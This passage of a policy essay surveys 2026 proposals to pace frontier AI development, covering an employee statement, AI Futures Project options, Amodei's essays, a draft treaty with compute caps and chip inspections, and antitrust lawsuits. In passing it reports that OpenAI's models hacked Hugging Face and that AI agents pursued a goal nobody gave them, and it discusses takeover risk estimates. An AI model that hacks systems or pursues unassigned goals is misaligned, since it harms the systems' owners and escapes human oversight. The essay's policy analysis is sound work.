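Many employees of leading AI companies want something milder. On 28 July 2026, the day after Amodei's post on open weights, more than 1,200 of them published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Mowshowitz reproduces the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories thought AI systems might soon take over much of AI research and speed it up beyond human control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

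The AI workers didn't ask any company to slow down yet, and their statement named no threshold. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, connected the statement to the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models that month. Experts told Nolan that no company could credibly slow down alone, because it would fall behind less cautious rivals.

The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Dean Ball, who had argued for regulating companies instead of models and by then worked at OpenAI, also signed. By one count in Mowshowitz's post, about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, and Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum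 grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures a few days later.

OpenAI, Google and Meta had all signed the letter against restricting open weights within the previous week. The employees' statement is compatible with that letter only because it doesn't specify how a slowdown would apply to models that anyone can download. OpenAI said it hoped to work on the tools with the open-source community.

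Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the statement was "softpedaling" the danger. He complained that "emerging risks" could mean either today's hacking incidents or the replacement of humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was ambiguous but thought the ambiguity was deliberate and justified by the number of people who signed.

### Four ways to slow American companies

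A week later, the forecasting group AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* offered more concrete options for the US government:

- a temporary pause, during which companies could use their computing power only to serve customers with existing models
- quotas, such as at least 70% of computing power for outside customers and 25% for safety research
- a delay before companies could use a new model to help with AI research, perhaps nine months after its training ended
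- a limit on estimated risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month

The group would start with the pause and later move to better but more difficult rules, either the quotas or the delay. None of the four depends on how many operations it took to train a particular model.

The quotas would leave about 5% of a company's computing power for making its models more capable. Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from ordinary research, so the group suggests making companies publish the code and results of work that counts as safety research. A company could still use the safety quota to improve its models, but it would pay the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors. The quota for customers might cause problems for open-weight developers, because other companies often run their models. Those developers might have to rent out the chips covered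 by that quota or leave them idle.

The limit on risk shows how dangerous the group thinks this period could be. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month for 18 months, and the risks were independent, the total would be:

1 − 0.99^54 ≈ 0.42

The group estimates, as an illustration, that a full-speed race would carry a 75% risk of an irreversible AI takeover, and that its limit could reduce this to about 40%. It admits that a limit of 1% a month is in one sense "enormously high". These estimates are guesses, and nobody has a tested way to measure such a risk. A limit on risk would therefore depend heavily on who estimated the risk, unlike a limit on chips, which auditors can count.

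### Amodei's case for pacing

In September, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026) called for the laboratories to coordinate on their pace. Nine days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies had to improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons: AI was speeding up the development of its own successors, and the Hugging Face hack had shown that a group of AI agents could pursue a goal nobody had given them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over much of the internet.

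Amodei thought a pause had "made little sense" in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. By 2026 he thought an extra year or two would be very useful. His plan had three steps:

- outside evaluators work inside each frontier company, with access like an employee's
- companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress
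- democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them

Anthropic committed to the first step. Within two days, leaders of other large AI companies had backed the call for a slowdown, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026).

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition made AI more dangerous, but objected to letting Amodei set the pace. Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, so a slowdown could protect its lead. This repeats the 2023 worry about incumbents, with better evidence. Amodei partly addresses the worry by asking governments to require outside evaluators at every frontier company, but the companies would still help decide how fast is too fast.

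The White House preferred a lighter approach. On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

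In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) called a full stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He asked instead for a legal speed limit that would prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replied that Anthropic was racing to superintelligence to set an example on safety, and that this made its competitors race too. Amodei concedes part of this, writing that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

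The proposals differ most in what they would limit and how they would measure it:

| Proposal | What it would limit | Measure | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 pause letter | Training | "More powerful than GPT-4" | At once |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Development of superintelligence | Capability | At once |
| Draft treaty | Training, chips and research | Training operations and chip numbers | When governments agree |
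| "Pacing the Frontier" | Nothing yet | None | Only if needed |
| AI Futures Project's options | How companies use their chips and models | Share of compute, age of model or estimated risk | At the latest, around when AI fully automates coding |
| Amodei's September plan | Rate of progress | Left for companies and governments to agree | First step at once |

### Why a halt needs a lower threshold

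A reporting threshold can be somewhat too high without doing much damage. For example, California misses a report if a model falls just below SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations. Setting the threshold for a ban too high is more serious, because a company could then legally train the model the ban was meant to prevent, and the result may be impossible to undo. The threshold for a ban therefore needs to be well below the amount of compute at which models become dangerous, although nobody knows what that amount is.

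Scher and colleagues chose a cap slightly below the training compute of models that were near the frontier in August 2025. Leading models now take about 10^27 operations, a thousand times more than the cap. But the margin shrinks as training methods improve. Suppose the first catastrophically dangerous model would take 10^27 operations today, and that this requirement falls threefold a year, the rate Scher and colleagues use. It would reach the cap after:

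log 1,000 ÷ log 3 ≈ 6.3 years

At Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold a year, it would take only three years. A halt that might last for decades can't work at that rate, so the draft treaty restricts research as well as training. It also lets the head of its technical body lower the cap immediately in an emergency, though the United States and China would both have to approve the change within thirty days. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would let officials raise its thresholds but not lower them.

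A cap this low would affect open-weight developers far more than any existing law does. DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.5 are all below SB 53's threshold, but the treaty would have banned training all three. Its research rules might also stop DeepSeek from publishing papers on how it made training more efficient, since others could use those methods to get more out of the compute the treaty allows.

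At Heim and Koessler's prices, a university that spent more than about $7,000 on chip time for one model would also need approval from both the American and the Chinese inspector. Heim and Koessler valued compute thresholds partly because a high one does not affect universities, but a threshold low enough for a lasting halt would.

The treaty would also favour the companies already ahead. They could keep selling models trained with 10^27 operations, while a newcomer could use only a thousandth as many. The treaty might still be justified if superintelligence is as dangerous as Scher and colleagues believe, but the start-ups that opposed SB 1047 would have a much stronger case against it than they had against the bill.

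### Checking that other countries have stopped

Unlike SB 53, which only requires companies to satisfy officials in California, a halt has to satisfy rival governments that expect each other to cheat. Scher and colleagues therefore rely mainly on locating and monitoring chips.

Scher and colleagues think inspectors could tell training from ordinary use because training moves far more data between chips. With slow enough cables, a data centre could answer users' questions but couldn't train a large model. Inspectors could also measure power use, install cameras and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. Chips that reliably reported their own use would make this easier, but the researchers think such chips would take two to five years to develop.

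Hidden chips are a bigger problem. Scher and colleagues think a site with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide and that intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. They call 1,000 "unclear", and think finding fewer than 100 could be quite difficult. They calculate that 16 H100s, running at half their peak speed in a low-precision format, would need two years to reach the cap of 10^24 operations. The same assumptions give these times for larger hidden sites:

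| Hidden H100 chips | Time to reach 10^24 operations |
|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years |
| 100 | 4 months |
| 1,000 | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 28 hours |

A government could therefore break the cap in 12 days at a site that its rivals might not find. One such run wouldn't produce superintelligence if the cap has a wide enough margin, but the same site could do a run thirty times larger within a year. The treaty depends on other sources of information to detect such runs, such as whistleblowers, surprise inspections and interviews with the few thousand or tens of thousands of people who have the necessary skills.

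Scher and colleagues compare their plan to arms control. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and international inspectors now monitor more than 700 nuclear facilities. These examples show that rival governments sometimes accept numerical limits and inspections. But a training run is much harder to observe from abroad than a large underground explosion, which instruments in other countries can detect.

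### What if rivals don't stop?

The most common objection to slowing down is that China would take the lead. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. The AI Futures Project estimates about a year, because Chinese companies learn partly by distilling American models and using American methods, and would have less to copy during a pause.

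The group adds that American companies can't yet protect their models from foreign spies. Racing ahead might therefore give China the same models almost immediately, while a slower company would have time to improve its security. If China came close to overtaking the United States, American companies could speed up again. This is a reasonable defence of a slowdown of several months, but it can't justify one lasting many years. Both groups think China would have to take part in a slowdown that long.

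The draft treaty would offer China more than Amodei would. It gives China the same veto as the United States and lets members keep using and buying AI chips under supervision. Amodei wants to cooperate with China on safety while continuing to restrict its access to chips. Those restrictions would preserve the American lead if talks failed, but they give China less reason to agree. The two governments took a small step in September by setting up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

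### Spare chips and published weights

Companies can keep buying chips during a pause on training. The largest training runs have been growing about fivefold a year. If chip supplies kept growing at that rate during a two-year pause, the first run after the pause could be 25 times larger than the last run before it. Models might then improve in one jump instead of gradually, and researchers would have little chance to learn from intermediate models.

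The AI Futures Project compares unused computing power to "dry tinder" and has proposed that countries be able to destroy each other's chips if an agreement collapses. Scher and colleagues would let officials cap chip production. They considered eliminating AI chips, which might delay a country that broke the treaty by a decade or more, but decided that this wasn't clearly worth losing useful AI services. Keeping the chips makes the treaty easier to accept but increases the danger if it fails.

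The quotas for outside customers avoid part of this problem, because companies would use most of their chips to earn money. They would still have the chips when the quotas ended.

Weights that are already public are harder to deal with. By mid-2025, developers had trained 50 to 100 models above the treaty's cap and published the weights of many. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using the published models. They would ban only large modifications, which is the purpose of the lower limit of 10^23 operations for further training.

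Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, 16 H100s could reach that limit in about 73 days, and the treaty wouldn't require anyone to monitor a cluster that small. Removing a model's safeguards takes far less compute than the limit allows. The limit could therefore prevent someone from using a huge training run to turn an old open model into a much stronger one, but it couldn't prevent them from making the model more dangerous with less compute.

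The treaty's chip rules would help control the very largest open models. The treaty counts memory as well as speed, and an unmonitored cluster could have no more than 1.28 terabytes of memory on its AI chips. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, so people would generally have to run it in a monitored facility unless they compressed it. Most earlier open models would fit within the limit, and no treaty can recall copies that people have already downloaded. This is an argument for agreeing on a halt before developers publish anything more dangerous.

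### Who would control the halt?

A halt strict enough to work would give governments a great deal of power. Officials would know where nearly all large groups of AI chips were, track researchers and decide what they could publish. Only the United States and China would have a veto at first, although other countries could join them later.

Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous. They think that if a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. They would reduce the risk of abuse by defining officials' powers narrowly and making the use of those powers more transparent.

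This argument is more convincing if superintelligence is close, because the treaty would then prevent a much greater concentration of power than it created. If superintelligence is decades away or impossible, people would live under the new controls with little benefit.

The AI Futures Project points out that a government could use subjective risk assessments to punish a company it disliked, while a limit on compute applies to everyone equally. The draft treaty sets fixed numerical limits, but it also lets inspectors refuse any run in the middle tier, so a Chinese inspector could block an American university's model, and vice versa.

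### The two lawsuits

Amodei warned in September that some agreements between companies would be "legally challenging" and need the government's support. He asked the government for a narrow exemption from competition law so that companies could discuss safety. Altman said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. On 18 September, less than a week after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

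Competition law makes it riskier for companies to agree to slow down together than to slow down separately, because customers can argue that an agreement deprived them of better products. A legal requirement would avoid much of this problem, since each company would be following the law rather than an agreement with its rivals.

On 12 November, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, asking a court in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The non-profits relied on California's laws against unfair business practices and cited the companies' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. A court order could bind only the companies in the case, so it wouldn't stop developers such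 as DeepSeek or Moonshot. The judge would also have to decide which models were advanced enough to be covered.
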